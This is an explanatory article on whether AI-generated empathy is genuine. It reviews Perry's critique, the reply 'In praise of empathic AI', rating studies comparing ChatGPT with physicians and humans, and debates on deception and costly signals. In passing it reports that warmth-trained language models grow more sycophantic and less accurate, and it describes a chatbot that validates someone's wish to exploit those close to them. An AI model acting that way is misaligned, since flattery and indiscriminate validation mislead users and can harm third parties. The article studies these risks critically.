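# Is AI empathy genuine? Jason D'Cruz, "In praise of empathic AI" and its critics

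## What did "In praise of empathic AI" claim, and what was it answering?

Empathy is the ability to understand what another person feels, to share the feeling to some degree, and to care how things go for them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text that many readers find empathic. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, psychologists and philosophers have argued over the value of that text. Some of the argument is about whether the models have any empathy, and the rest is about the effect on readers, who may feel better whether or not they do.

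Two short journal articles framed the dispute. In 2023 Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published a commentary in *Nature Human Behaviour* titled "AI will never convey the essence of human empathy". Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues replied with "In praise of empathic AI", a three-page article in the February 2024 issue of *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*.

Jason D'Cruz, who co-wrote the reply, is a philosopher at the University at Albany. According to the university, he works mainly on trust and trustworthiness and leads a project with IBM on how trustworthy users find AI. He was the third of four authors, and the other three are psychologists. Michael Inzlicht of the University of Toronto led the paper, Daryl Cameron was the second author, and Paul Bloom was the last. The four call themselves an unusual group because they had previously disagreed about what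 empathy is and whether people should be for or against it. (Bloom had written a book called *Against Empathy*.) They did agree that a person who receives an expression of empathy may feel understood, and that this is good for people.

### The components of empathy

Psychologists usually split empathy into three components. Suppose a friend comes home from a job interview, says that it went fine, and starts washing dishes that are already clean. Working out that it went badly and that she is embarrassed is cognitive empathy, also called perspective-taking. Feeling your own spirits sink along with hers is affective empathy. Wanting her to feel better, which leads you to cancel your evening and stay, is empathic concern. These components don't always occur together. A good con artist has plenty of cognitive empathy but no empathic concern, and a person overwhelmed by someone else's grief may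 have so much affective empathy that they can't help.

The two sides hardly differ on the first component. In *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a reply to Perry, the Lund University philosophers Tagesson and Stenseke (2024) hold that AI already has cognitive empathy to a degree, since it can identify human emotions. Perry agrees. In *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024), a longer treatment of the subject for psychotherapists, she and three co-authors grant that AI will probably do quite well at recognising emotional states. They say that AI, at least in its current form, lacks the other two components: it feels neither joy nor sorrow, and it has no concern for anyone.

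A fourth notion, the expression of empathy, matters as much as these three. It is any wording or behaviour that conveys empathy, whether or not there is a feeling behind it. Both a friend and a chatbot can express empathy by saying "I'm so sorry, that sounds awful."

### Perry's argument

Perry starts by granting something. People find empathic text from an AI convincing and valuable until they learn that an AI wrote it; *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) and Tagesson and Stenseke both give this as her starting point. She then offers two reasons why learning the source spoils the effect. One is about shared feeling, and in steps it goes roughly like this:

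1. Part of what people want from empathy is the sense that someone else feels their pain or joy with them.
2. An AI has no feelings to share, and people know this.
3. So a person who learns that an AI wrote the words loses that sense, however good the words are.

Her other reason is about cost:

1. Empathy takes time and emotional effort, and people have a limited supply of both, so they choose whom to spend it on.
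2. Because they choose, their empathy tells the recipient that he or she matters to them.
3. An AI's reply costs it no time and no emotion, and the next user would get one just as warm.
4. So the reply does not mark the recipient as important.

Her conclusion is the title of the commentary. In the passages that Tagesson and Stenseke quote, she writes that knowing AI generated the words "demolishes any potential for sensing" that anyone shares the feeling, and that the words fail to show that "the recipient holds any unique importance".

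Both arguments depend on what the recipient knows. Someone who mistook a chatbot's message for a friend's would feel accompanied and singled out, which is consistent with Perry's reasoning. Her claim is therefore partly a prediction about how people react when they know the source, and experiments can test that prediction.

The version of the argument for therapists is milder than the 2023 title. Rubin and colleagues allow that untruthful expressions of shared feeling "may still have some benefits". They expect chatbots to serve patients who want practical tools, such as coping exercises, better than patients who want somebody to care. They say that most of their proposal is theoretical and needs testing.

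### The reply

Early in the paper, Inzlicht and colleagues acknowledge that some people think language models are not, and perhaps never can be, empathic, but they decline to enter that debate. They use "expressions of empathy" as a neutral term and ask when such expressions help the people who receive them and when they do harm.

"In praise of empathic AI" cites Perry twice. It first cites her at the start, for the view that models cannot be empathic, which it sets aside. Much later, in discussing risks, it credits her with the idea that people may feel most cared for when someone has made an effort for them in particular, and calls this an open empirical question. Between these citations, the paper also raises her point about knowing the source, but doesn't name her. It says it is "legitimate to wonder" whether people would reject empathy once they know that it comes from a system like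 ChatGPT.

"In praise of empathic AI" answers with a few findings from other researchers. People become more open to advice from AI as they have good experiences with it. Replika, a companion chatbot, had two million users at the time, and some of them regarded it as a boyfriend or girlfriend, which the paper compares to viewers getting caught up in a television character's life. People also tell virtual agents things they would not tell a person, because they worry less about being judged, and afterwards they feel as good as if they had told a person.

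Replika users are a problem for Perry if "any potential" is meant literally, because they know they are talking to software and feel cared for anyway. But they went looking for an artificial companion and kept using it, so although their attachment shows that people can feel this way, it doesn't show how often everyone else would.

The part of the article that earns the word "praise" is a list of four advantages that the authors claim for ChatGPT over human beings:

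- It does not avoid expressing empathy for strangers, as people tend to.
- It does not tire. People become reluctant to empathize as time goes on, and ChatGPT's expressions showed no decline.
- It does not favour a group. People empathize more readily with members of their own ethnic, racial or religious group, whereas ChatGPT expressed empathy equally for different groups.
- It does not bend rules for the person it empathizes with. People will break norms of fairness to benefit someone they feel for; ChatGPT declined to, and gave fairness as its reason.

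All four rest on the authors' own informal prompting of ChatGPT in 2023, using prompts modelled on classic psychology experiments and published in an online supplement. The article itself gives no number of trials, scoring method or statistics for these tests, and says only that the results "suggest" the differences. Published experiments support the human half of each comparison, while the machine half rests on what four researchers saw when they tried a product that its maker has since replaced many times. It is fairly safe to say that software doesn't tire, but whether it treats groups even-handedly depends on how a company has trained a particular model, and the next model could differ.

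The first two advantages are also Perry's cost argument seen from the other side. ChatGPT does not avoid strangers or run out of patience because responding costs it nothing, and that is exactly her reason for thinking that its response says nothing about the recipient. She and the four authors agree on the fact and disagree on whether to count it as a merit. (Perry has since rebuilt this part of her case, in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), around what empathy leads people to expect of each other later.)

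### The study of doctors and ChatGPT

The article's only outside evidence that ChatGPT's words come across as more empathic than human ones is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). It was the best-known result of its kind at the time, but an early one, obtained with GPT-3.5 a few weeks after ChatGPT's release.

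The researchers randomly selected 195 exchanges from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where members post medical questions and verified professionals volunteer answers. In each exchange, a physician had replied in October 2022. That December, the researchers pasted each question into a fresh ChatGPT session. For each exchange, three health professionals from a team of five read the question and both answers, which were in random order and had any text that revealed the chatbot removed. They picked the better answer and scored both on five-point scales for "the quality of information provided" and "the empathy or bedside manner provided".

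The evaluators preferred the chatbot's answers to the physicians' in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. The chatbot's answers averaged 3.65 for empathy, against 2.15 for the physicians', and 4.13 for quality, against 3.26. The evaluators rated 45.1% of the chatbot's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

Length explains some of this, though apparently not all. The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52. When one person feared going blind after splashing bleach into an eye, the physician's three-sentence reply opened "Sounds like you will be fine", while ChatGPT's reply expressed sympathy and went on for three paragraphs. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at the longest quarter of the physicians' answers, the preference for the chatbot fell to 62.0%. They warn that raters may have mistaken length for empathy, that nobody had validated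 the two scales, and that no patient took part.

Inzlicht and colleagues describe this study loosely. They write that professionals perceived ChatGPT as making "higher quality diagnoses" than physicians, but the raters scored the quality of information and were not asked to assess diagnoses. In one exchange, the physician suggested a diagnosis, an infected pilonidal cyst, while ChatGPT listed several possible causes and advised an examination; the raters scored ChatGPT higher for quality. The same wording appears in the version that Inzlicht published, under the same title, in the Fall 2024 issue of *Rotman Management*. The article also calls the raters "disinterested third parties". They did not know which answers came from ChatGPT, but all five were co-authors of the study, which Ayers and colleagues list as a limitation and a possible source of bias.

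Neither slip affects the empathy scores. A bigger problem for the exchange with Perry is that the raters did not know which responses came from AI. Perry had already granted that people respond well to AI-written empathy when they do not know its source, so a blind comparison cannot count against her, however large the difference in scores. Inzlicht and colleagues partly recognize this. In a box beside the main text, they say the central question is how recipients judge these expressions, and they call for research that starts from the recipient.

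### What the authors concede

About a third of the article is about harm, and some of what it contains is as severe as anything in Perry. The authors say flatly that to deploy empathic AI without telling users is dishonest and manipulative, and that a technology should not depend on people's naivety in order to work. (Whether telling them is enough to remove the deception is a further dispute.)

"In praise of empathic AI" also considers the harm that abundant AI empathy might do. People who get used to empathy that never flags may come to find the conditional, restrained human kind disappointing, and end up lonelier. Care workers could lose jobs, and people in general might leave it to AI to express concern and get worse at doing so themselves, much as drivers who rely on GPS may forget how to navigate their own town. But the paper also raises the possibility that people will use AI to correct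 their own biases and so empathize better.

"In praise of empathic AI" also warns that users charmed by a chatbot may put its maker's interests ahead of their own. Unconditional empathy may also contribute to harm, and the paper gives the example of a chatbot that validates someone's wish to exploit the people close to them. The paper leaves open whether AI has the moral discernment to withhold empathy when it should. This last risk is in tension with the advantages the paper lists, because a system that tirelessly gives warmth to every stranger is close to one that gives it whatever the stranger intends.

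"In praise of empathic AI" reaches a mild conclusion. Its authors are "intrigued" by the potential of empathic AI and would welcome serious research into designing it well.

### Does setting the question aside answer Perry?

In a newsletter post, *The Anti-Anti Approach*, Inzlicht (2024) admitted that the article's cheerful title was click-bait. He said that he and his three co-authors had been less interested in cheering for AI than in defending it from criticism they thought was misguided. He named Perry, by then a friend, as the first to make that criticism. As he retells it, she argues that AI is not conscious and so cannot feel empathy, and that human empathy feels special because of human limits.

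The retelling omits that, in the words Tagesson and Stenseke quote, the harm comes from the recipient's *knowing* that an AI wrote the message. If Perry had argued only that machines lack feelings, it would be fair to answer that people may benefit anyway and leave the question of machine feeling for later. That answer works against her actual argument only if the benefit does not depend on what recipients believe about the source. And since "In praise of empathic AI" insists that users be told the source, the benefit has to hold when the recipient knows.

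Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, tested something close to that case. They took 65 of Ayers's exchanges and recruited American adults online, 1,454 of whom passed their checks. Each person read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and scored the answer. The researchers varied who had really written it and, separately, who the reader thought had written it. The mean empathy scores, out of five, were:

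| Who wrote the answer | Readers told "chatbot" | Readers told "physician" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Physician | 2.33 | 2.58 |

Believing that a chatbot wrote the answer lowered the score by about a third of a point for ChatGPT's text and a quarter of a point for the physicians'. Changing the text moved the score by about a full point. Belief therefore matters, as Perry said it would, but "demolishes" is much too strong a word for this result, because ChatGPT's answers still scored far higher than the physicians' when readers knew who had written them.

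It is less clear how far that finding generalizes. The human answers were short notes from volunteers, and the coders Ruben and colleagues trained found them far more hurried than ChatGPT's. A question about blood pressure may also be a poor test of the loss Perry describes, because the person asking mainly wants to know what to do. Rating an answer four out of five for bedside manner also doesn't mean that the rater feels less alone.

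Later work suggests that the loss is largest roughly where Perry's argument predicts. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), a series of experiments from her own group, the perceived source mattered mainly for replies that emphasised emotional sharing and care. People who merely suspected that AI had helped with a human's reply also found it less empathic and less supportive. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (January 2026) is closer to the recipient-first research that *In praise of empathic AI* called for, since participants received empathy about situations in their own lives. They rated the AI's replies higher and reported feeling better after them, but still tended to choose a human when given the choice. The humans were strangers, so the study doesn't show how a chatbot compares with a friend. A 2026 review,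 *AI-Generated Empathy*, finds the same pattern across the recent literature.

On this evidence, the reply to Perry is about half right. Clear, patient, validating words do people some good even when they know a machine produced them, whether or not the machine feels anything. But the sense that someone shares your feeling, or has chosen to care about you in particular, does seem to depend on what you believe about the source. For that part, the question that "In praise of empathic AI" sets aside, whether the machine feels anything, still matters.

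Tagesson and Stenseke think such beliefs are a weak foundation for Perry's case because they can change. They point to a 2023 experiment in which participants who were told that an AI had caring motives found it more empathic than others did. The result does show that attitudes to AI are malleable, but the higher perceived empathy followed a belief about the AI's motives that the researchers had planted. A company that raised its chatbot's ratings in the same way would be relying on the naivety that Inzlicht and colleagues say no technology should rely on.

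## Does care expressed without feeling deceive the person who receives it?

Suppose a man writes that his sister has not spoken to him since their father's funeral, and a language model replies, "I'm so sorry, that sounds painful." To deceive someone is, roughly, to intentionally cause them to believe something false, so whether this reply deceives him depends on what he comes to believe. He might think a person wrote it. He might know an AI wrote it but think the AI feels sorry for him. Or he might think the AI feels nothing and still feel cared for.

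The wording matters less than it seems to. "That sounds painful" is a judgement about the person's situation, and it is correct whatever produced it. "I'm so sorry" is literally about the writer's feelings. Rubin and colleagues count any such claim by an AI as untruthful, and Perry makes the same complaint in Nautilus' *Your chatbot friend is only pretending to like you* about chatbots that claim to feel a user's pain. This objection is a little strict for "I'm so sorry". A hotel clerk who says sorry about the noise doesn't deceive guests, because nobody takes the phrase as a report on the clerk's emotions. "I feel your pain" is harder to excuse, but it deceives only a person who believes it.

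### When the reader thinks a person wrote it

The man believes that somebody read about the funeral and cared enough to answer, but nobody did. If whoever runs the service meant him to believe this, or chose to let him, they clearly deceived him. Inzlicht and his co-authors condemn such deception as firmly as their critics do.

The usual example is Koko, an online service where people ask one another for emotional support, though the case is less clear-cut than its reputation suggests. In October 2022 Koko let its helpers generate replies with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and then edit, send or reject them. About 4,000 people received support this way, in some 30,000 messages. In January 2023 the co-founder, Rob Morris, wrote on Twitter that people had rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than purely human ones and that response times had halved, but that the replies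 lost their effect when people found out a machine had helped to write them. In a passage quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology, he added that machines have no lived experience, so "that sounds hard" rings false when it comes from one.

Many readers took this to mean that Koko had fooled vulnerable people, who recoiled when they found out. Morris said they had misunderstood. In Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, he explained that the "people" in his tweet were himself and his team. He said users learned about the bot when they signed up, and that each AI-assisted message was labelled "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". Koko had dropped the feature after a few days because the messages "felt kind of sterile". Other reports cast doubt on how clear the disclosure was. According to Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting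 with AI-chatbot advice*, users did not appear to have been alerted up front, and Ars Technica noticed that the introduction to Koko's server promised "real people who truly get you".

Inzlicht and colleagues cite the Gizmodo report when they wonder whether people would reject empathy they know comes from AI. The report is poor evidence that they would. If Morris's account is right, users gave high ratings to messages they knew a bot had helped write, and it was his own team who found the messages empty. If the sceptics are right, the high ratings came from users who thought they were hearing from other people, so the ratings aren't evidence of how people respond when they know AI is involved.

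A human also read each request and decided what to send, much as a friend chooses and posts a sympathy card. The friend's choice is what counts, even though a stranger wrote the verse. But everyone knows this about cards, so Koko's messages were as innocent as a card only if the people who received them knew how the helpers had produced them.

### When the reader thinks the AI feels something

A user who reads the label "AI assistant" knows that the program is a machine but may still think that it feels sorry for them. The disclosure rule in "In praise of empathic AI" requires more than such a label. Inzlicht and colleagues write that users deserve to know that the empathy comes from a source that "by most intuitions, has no real emotions".

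People easily pick up beliefs about a chatbot's inner life. In the experiment that Tagesson and Stenseke use against Perry, everyone talked to the same mental health chatbot. According to Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023), most of the participants told beforehand that the bot was caring said afterwards that it was, while those told that it had no motives said that it had none.

A name, a voice or an advertisement can lead people to believe that a company's product feels for them. If the company encourages this belief knowing it is false, it deceives them, even if every screen is labelled "AI". A user who forms the belief alone, despite a clear statement to the contrary, is mistaken rather than deceived, though ignorance is a weak defence for a company that notices the mistake and earns money from it.

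Clear disclaimers may not work. When Inzlicht and his co-authors tried ChatGPT, its replies suggested that it resonated with their feelings, but also included a statement that it could not share feelings the way humans do. They wondered how much such disclaimers matter.

A disclaimer can't keep some people from being deceived. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, discuss patients with mild to moderate dementia, who might mistake simulated empathy for real empathy and be better off for it. Robot pets already ease loneliness in such patients. Halpern, a bioethicist, and other colleagues had earlier argued that comfort based on deception is so disrespectful that carers should look for alternatives, such as supervised visits from real animals.

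Both sides of this argument assume that the AI feels nothing, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* (2026) states flatly that language models "do not possess emotions". But researchers can find patterns of activity inside language models that correspond to emotions such as fear or sadness, and they can change what a model writes by strengthening a pattern. So a model can have internal states that shape its behaviour, as emotions do in people. These experiments can't settle whether the model feels anything when such a pattern is active. An honest disclosure would therefore be that nobody has good evidence that the system feels anything, which is weaker than a guarantee that it doesn't.

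Montemayor and colleagues argue that even a conscious system built on chips would lack the social and emotional motivation that makes one creature attend to another.

### When the reader knows, and feels cared for anyway

Someone who knows that a program wrote "I'm so sorry", believes that it feels nothing, and still takes comfort from the message has not been deceived about the program's care. Inzlicht and colleagues think this happens, and they explain it by comparing it to fiction. Viewers become absorbed in the life of a television character they know is invented, which psychologists call narrative transportation, and nobody accuses the scriptwriter of lying.

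The comparison with fiction shows that strong feelings don't require false beliefs, but it is less help with the feeling of being cared for. Viewers feel sorry for characters who never feel sorry for them, and a novel can't include advice about a particular reader's sister or respond when he explains what happened at the funeral. Drama therapy is a closer parallel. A therapist might play a client's dead father and make the apology that the father never made. The client knows who is speaking, but the words are about his own life and may still move him. However, a real person has set up the scene for his sake, and they both know when it is over.

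The paper's main evidence for this kind of comfort is also weaker than it looks, because Inzlicht and colleagues don't report whether Replika's users think the software cares about them. Someone who calls a chatbot his girlfriend may well think it does. In that case, some of the attachment the paper describes could rest on the mistake its disclosure rule is meant to prevent.

Montemayor and colleagues make an objection that would apply even to a user with no false beliefs. They write that simulated empathy is "manipulative and misleading" because it sets off responses in the recipient's "social brain" that ought to occur only when a living creature is in tune with him. On this view, the user reacts this way whatever he believes, just as two equal lines with arrowheads pointing different ways still look unequal after you have measured them. But a person who has measured the lines isn't wrong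 about their length, and by the same reasoning the user isn't wrong about the chatbot.

He may still be easier to influence. Even if he has no false beliefs about the chatbot's emotions, the warm feeling can incline him to trust the company, keep paying, or accept what the chatbot tells him about his sister. Accepting what it tells him is a real hazard because *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) links a friendlier manner to worse answers, so he could come away with a false picture of his own family.

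The three authors also argue, for medicine only, that good care needs a clinician who responds to the patient's emotions as they shift. They cite studies in which patients first drop hints, such as saying anxiously that "my headache just kept coming back", and tell the rest only when they sense that the doctor has grasped its importance. Patients are more likely to follow treatment if they trust the doctor, and they trust a doctor who seems genuinely worried when there is reason to worry. Cancer patients who sensed empathy when they discussed their diagnosis coped better afterwards.

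Montemayor and colleagues explicitly deny that the doctor must feel what the patient feels. In their view, the giver of empathy needs no particular inner sensation, so long as the exchange is between emotional beings and the giver's attention is on the other person. This position is more careful than the slogan "no feeling, no empathy", but their evidence leaves a gap. It concerns what patients *perceived*, and a doctor who acted the part well enough would presumably get the same results. The studies they cite also don't compare a doctor with a machine.

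Inzlicht and colleagues cite contrary findings on disclosure, in which people told virtual agents things they kept from human beings. Both results could be true. A patient who is ashamed of his drinking may prefer a listener that can't judge him, while a patient who is frightened by a headache wants somebody to notice his fear. Medicine also usually defines empathy less strictly than Montemayor and colleagues do. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a plan for a research review, notes that health care mostly defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, which AI can plausibly do.

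Montemayor and colleagues allow some use of AI with competent patients who know what it is, but they don't want anyone to call it empathy. They imagine a "smart journal" that gives people feedback on how they are feeling.

### What remains when nobody is deceived

The complaint about the name is stronger than it sounds. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) distinguishes several capabilities that are all called empathy and shows that three medical uses of AI each need a different set of them. A patient who sees a product labeled "empathic" can't tell from the label which of these capabilities it has.

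A larger question is whether something is missing even when everyone knows the AI feels nothing. Shteynberg, Halpern and colleagues (2024) ask this in a short letter, *Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?* The best-known reason to answer yes comes from a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted while you floated in a tank with electrodes in your brain. You could seem to write a great novel or make a friend, and you wouldn't know that it wasn't happening. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in, because they want to actually do things and be in contact with the world, as well as to feel as though they are. By the same reasoning, people want someone to care about them as well as to feel cared for.

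Nozick's experience machine is a much better analogy for a user who thinks a person wrote to him than for one who knows a chatbot did. The machine works by hiding the truth, whereas a user who knows that the chatbot feels nothing has not lost contact with reality. He is comforted while knowing that nobody is sorry for him. Whether he is worse off depends on what the comfort replaces. It may replace nothing at two in the morning, when his friends are asleep, but if it leads him to stop ringing them in the daytime, he loses some of the support he had.

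Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI empathy to placebos, treatments with no active ingredient that help because the patient expects them to. In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026), he suggests that even clear benefits may not justify using AI for empathy. The traditional worry about placebos is that the doctor has to lie, and this worry also applies to any service that hides its use of AI or lets people think the AI has feelings.

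The placebo comparison is a much weaker objection to open use, because placebos can work without deception. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment on guilt in which one group took a pill they knew was a placebo and another took it believing it was a guilt-reducing drug. Both groups felt less guilty than people who took nothing. If disclosed AI empathy works the same way, the remaining question is whether to offer it when a real treatment, human empathy, exists. Thornton told the Association for Psychological Science that providing good human empathy deserves at least as much emphasis, and that people who had it would probably turn to AI less.

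*The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, raises the further objection that a patient in a clinic can justifiably expect mutual recognition. This idea from Hegel means, roughly, that each person acknowledges the other as a person. A chatbot can't do this, and telling the patient that it is a chatbot doesn't help. The argument is strong against a hospital that uses software where it should provide a nurse, but it has little force against an app that someone uses at home, where no clinician owed them a conversation.

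Health systems are short of money for the hours that human empathy takes. Montemayor and colleagues fear that if hospitals can call a program empathic, patients may gradually stop expecting a person to respond when they suffer. They offer no data for this prediction. But the harm they describe could happen even if everyone understood what the program was, and it would also affect patients who had never used it.

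## What is lost when empathy costs the giver nothing?

Perry's argument about effort applies even to a user who knows exactly what a chatbot is. He can still lack something that a friend's sympathy would have given him. In 2023 Perry described this as the sense that you matter to someone who has chosen to give you their limited time and energy. In *Empathy as a predictive signal* she describes it as information about the future, because someone's genuine empathy leads you to revise your expectations of how close the two of you will be and how committed they will be. Empathy that takes little effort, or is automated or outsourced, gives you less reason to revise those expectations, and Perry proposes that this is why people devalue it.

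Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin who works with Perry, told the Association for Psychological Science that empathy between people builds the relationship they will turn to when they next need help.

### How a kind act can be evidence

Suppose Ruth has lost her job and wonders whether Tom, a friend of a few months, will stand by her through a bad year. She puts the chance at 50%. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Tom sends a kind message. If 90% of committed friends and 90% of uncommitted friends would send one, the message gives Ruth no reason to change her estimate.

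Then Tom crosses the country to spend the weekend with her. Suppose 60% of committed friends would do this, but only 10% of uncommitted ones. Out of 200 friends like Tom, 100 of each kind, 60 committed and 10 uncommitted friends would make the trip. Tom is one of those 70, so the chance that he is committed is 60/70, or about 86%.

This is Bayes' rule. If *p* is the chance Ruth starts with, and *c* and *u* are the shares of committed and uncommitted friends who would do a given thing, the new chance is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*u*). Starting from 50% each time, it gives:

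| What happens | Committed friends | Uncommitted friends | Chance that Tom is committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| He sends a kind message | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| He makes a long visit | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| He does not visit | 40% | 90% | 31% |
| He writes a long, thoughtful letter | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| He sends such a letter when AI can write it | 80% | 60% | 57% |

An AI sends a kind message to everyone who describes a bad day, so Ruth can't learn from one whether she matters to it. She can rely on the chatbot more than on Tom to answer at three in the morning, but she knew that before it replied. Its sympathy also gives her no reason to expect other help she might need from a friend, such as a spare room.

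Economists and biologists call an act like the visit a costly signal, but the effort or expense matters only because it deters people who don't care. A text that reads "Good luck at the interview today" takes ten seconds to send, yet it is good evidence of care if an uncommitted friend would have forgotten the date. A firm that sends every departing employee an expensive bouquet gives them little evidence that it cares.

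The third row of the table shows a drawback of informative acts. If Tom could have come and didn't, Ruth has reason to think less of the friendship. Anyone who turns to a friend for sympathy runs this risk, and its absence may be part of a chatbot's appeal.

The last two rows show how AI can weaken messages between people. Once a thoughtful letter takes no effort, many more uncommitted friends will send one, so Tom's letter becomes weaker evidence of his commitment even if he wrote every word himself. In the Behavioral Design Podcast episode *Empathy and AI with Michael Inzlicht* (2025), a host described a text her husband received that still had ChatGPT's introductory line at the top. She said it was worse when he learned that the text came from his mother.

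### The AI penalty

Researchers can isolate the effect of a reply's perceived source by showing everyone AI-written replies and varying only who they say wrote them. Matan Rubin, Perry and four co-authors did this in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, which reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the first, 725 people described a recent emotional experience. The researchers told some that an AI was writing a reply and the rest that another participant was. After 60 seconds, everyone saw a reply from GPT-4.

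People who thought a person had written the reply rated it as more empathic by 0.34 of a standard deviation, a modest difference. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who believed the writer was human would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. Contrary to some summaries of the work, the wording of the replies varied, because the model answered each person's own story. But it had the same instructions in both groups, so the writing should have been equally good on average.

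Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the experiment with a Google model and 272 usable participants and found a somewhat larger difference of 0.47 standard deviations. Ong and his colleagues call this drop in ratings the AI penalty. Both groups still rated the replies above eight out of ten on average.

The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that the penalty almost vanished for replies that stressed understanding rather than shared feeling or concern. This fits Perry's older point about shared feeling at least as well as her newer one about prediction. The supposed human was an anonymous stranger online who was not going to support anyone through a bad year. If people valued empathy only because it predicts commitment, the human label should have made very little difference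 here. Perry could answer that people bring habits from real friendships into an experiment, which is plausible, but these studies can't show it.

In *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, a conference talk in Barcelona, Perry (2026) described a better test, in which experiments directly varied the storyteller's and the responder's effort. Perceived human effort strongly predicted the empathy, trust and support people reported. Her abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes. The trust result matters most for the new argument because trust is about what someone will do next.

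### The AI advantage

When people compare AI's words with human ones, they usually rate AI's higher, which Ong and his colleagues call the AI advantage. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) tested this advantage against stronger human responders than busy doctors on Reddit. In four preregistered experiments, 556 raters read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person. The human replies came from the best five of ten online writers in the first two experiments, and from five volunteers at a Toronto crisis line in the other two.

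The first group of 54 raters, who didn't know the sources, scored AI's compassion at 4.08 out of five and the selected writers' at 3.50. AI led the crisis volunteers by 0.83 of a point when raters didn't know the sources. Knowing the sources cut that lead by more than half, to 0.38.

There are two reasons not to read this as a defeat for experts in empathy. The volunteers had trained for telephone calls, where tone of voice and well-timed questions matter a lot, but here they had to write a single reply. The raters were also judging sympathy meant for somebody else. In an earlier experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, which Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe, the recipients themselves were the raters, and they felt equally heard by people and by AI when the labels were accurate.

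Part of AI's advantage may come from following a formula. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, researchers compared 3,265 replies from six models with 1,290 human ones, coding each for ten tactics, such as paraphrasing and validating feelings. A single sequence of tactics fitted 83–90% of the AI replies in one sample and 60–83% in a second. The human replies varied more. Mark Thornton's compatible explanation, in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, is that a model trained on many people's writing blends their ways of comforting one another, much as the average of many guesses beats most individual guesses.

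The AI replies follow a good formula, which explains their high scores and also supports Perry's argument. A reader may find one such reply considerate, but after seeing fifty they know that everyone gets the same treatment. Experiments that show people only a few replies won't detect this change.

### What people choose

People may rate one source's empathy highly and still prefer to go to another. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Joshua Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht let participants choose between a human reply and an AI one, and labelled both truthfully in every study. In the first three studies, participants imagined situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in the night. In the fourth, they described six situations from their own lives.

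| Study | Participants | Writers of the human replies | Choices for a human | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 adults online | Research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 students | Research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 students | Selected writers and crisis volunteers | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 adults online | Strangers online | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The last column is in points on a seven-point scale, for overall quality in the first study and for empathy in the others. AI's lead was much smaller in the third study, where the human writers were better, and in the fourth, where a stranger wrote to a real person about that person's own life. Each participant in the fourth study rated a human reply to a situation for which they had wanted a human, and an AI reply to a different situation for which they had wanted AI. Some of AI's lead there could therefore come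 from the kind of problem people bring to it.

Participants mildly preferred humans, since they would have chosen them 50% of the time if they had no preference. About a quarter of the participants in the first and fourth studies chose AI most of the time.

Wenger and colleagues also asked participants how much effort had gone into each reply. Replies that seemed more effortful also seemed more empathic, as Perry would expect. But in all four studies, participants thought the AI replies had taken more effort than the human ones. They may have answered as if the AI were a person, or they may have judged only the text and forgotten that AI doesn't tire. The link between perceived effort and perceived empathy is also only a correlation, and people who like a reply may assume that its writer worked hard.

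Perry's group also offered people a choice between an immediate reply from a chatbot and a slower one from a person. Nautilus reports that 40% of participants would wait up to two years for a person's reply rather than have a chatbot's at once. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) more cautiously reports waits of days or weeks. Choosing a two-year wait in an experiment is much easier than actually waiting that long, and the other 60% took the chatbot. Some people chose to wait just so that a human would *read* what they had written, without replying. This result is more telling because they would receive no comforting words, so all they could have wanted was another person's attention.

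The review *AI-Generated Empathy*, by Perry, Inzlicht, Ong and Amit Goldenberg, finds that people generally prefer human empathy, sometimes even when they have to wait for it.

### Whether the comfort lasts

Ratings and choices don't show whether someone is better off a year later. According to APS Observer's *Teaching* column on the review, many of the 23 studies it covered were short-term, and many left out factors such as loneliness, culture and wellbeing. A supportive reply could improve someone's mood for an hour but make no difference a few days later.

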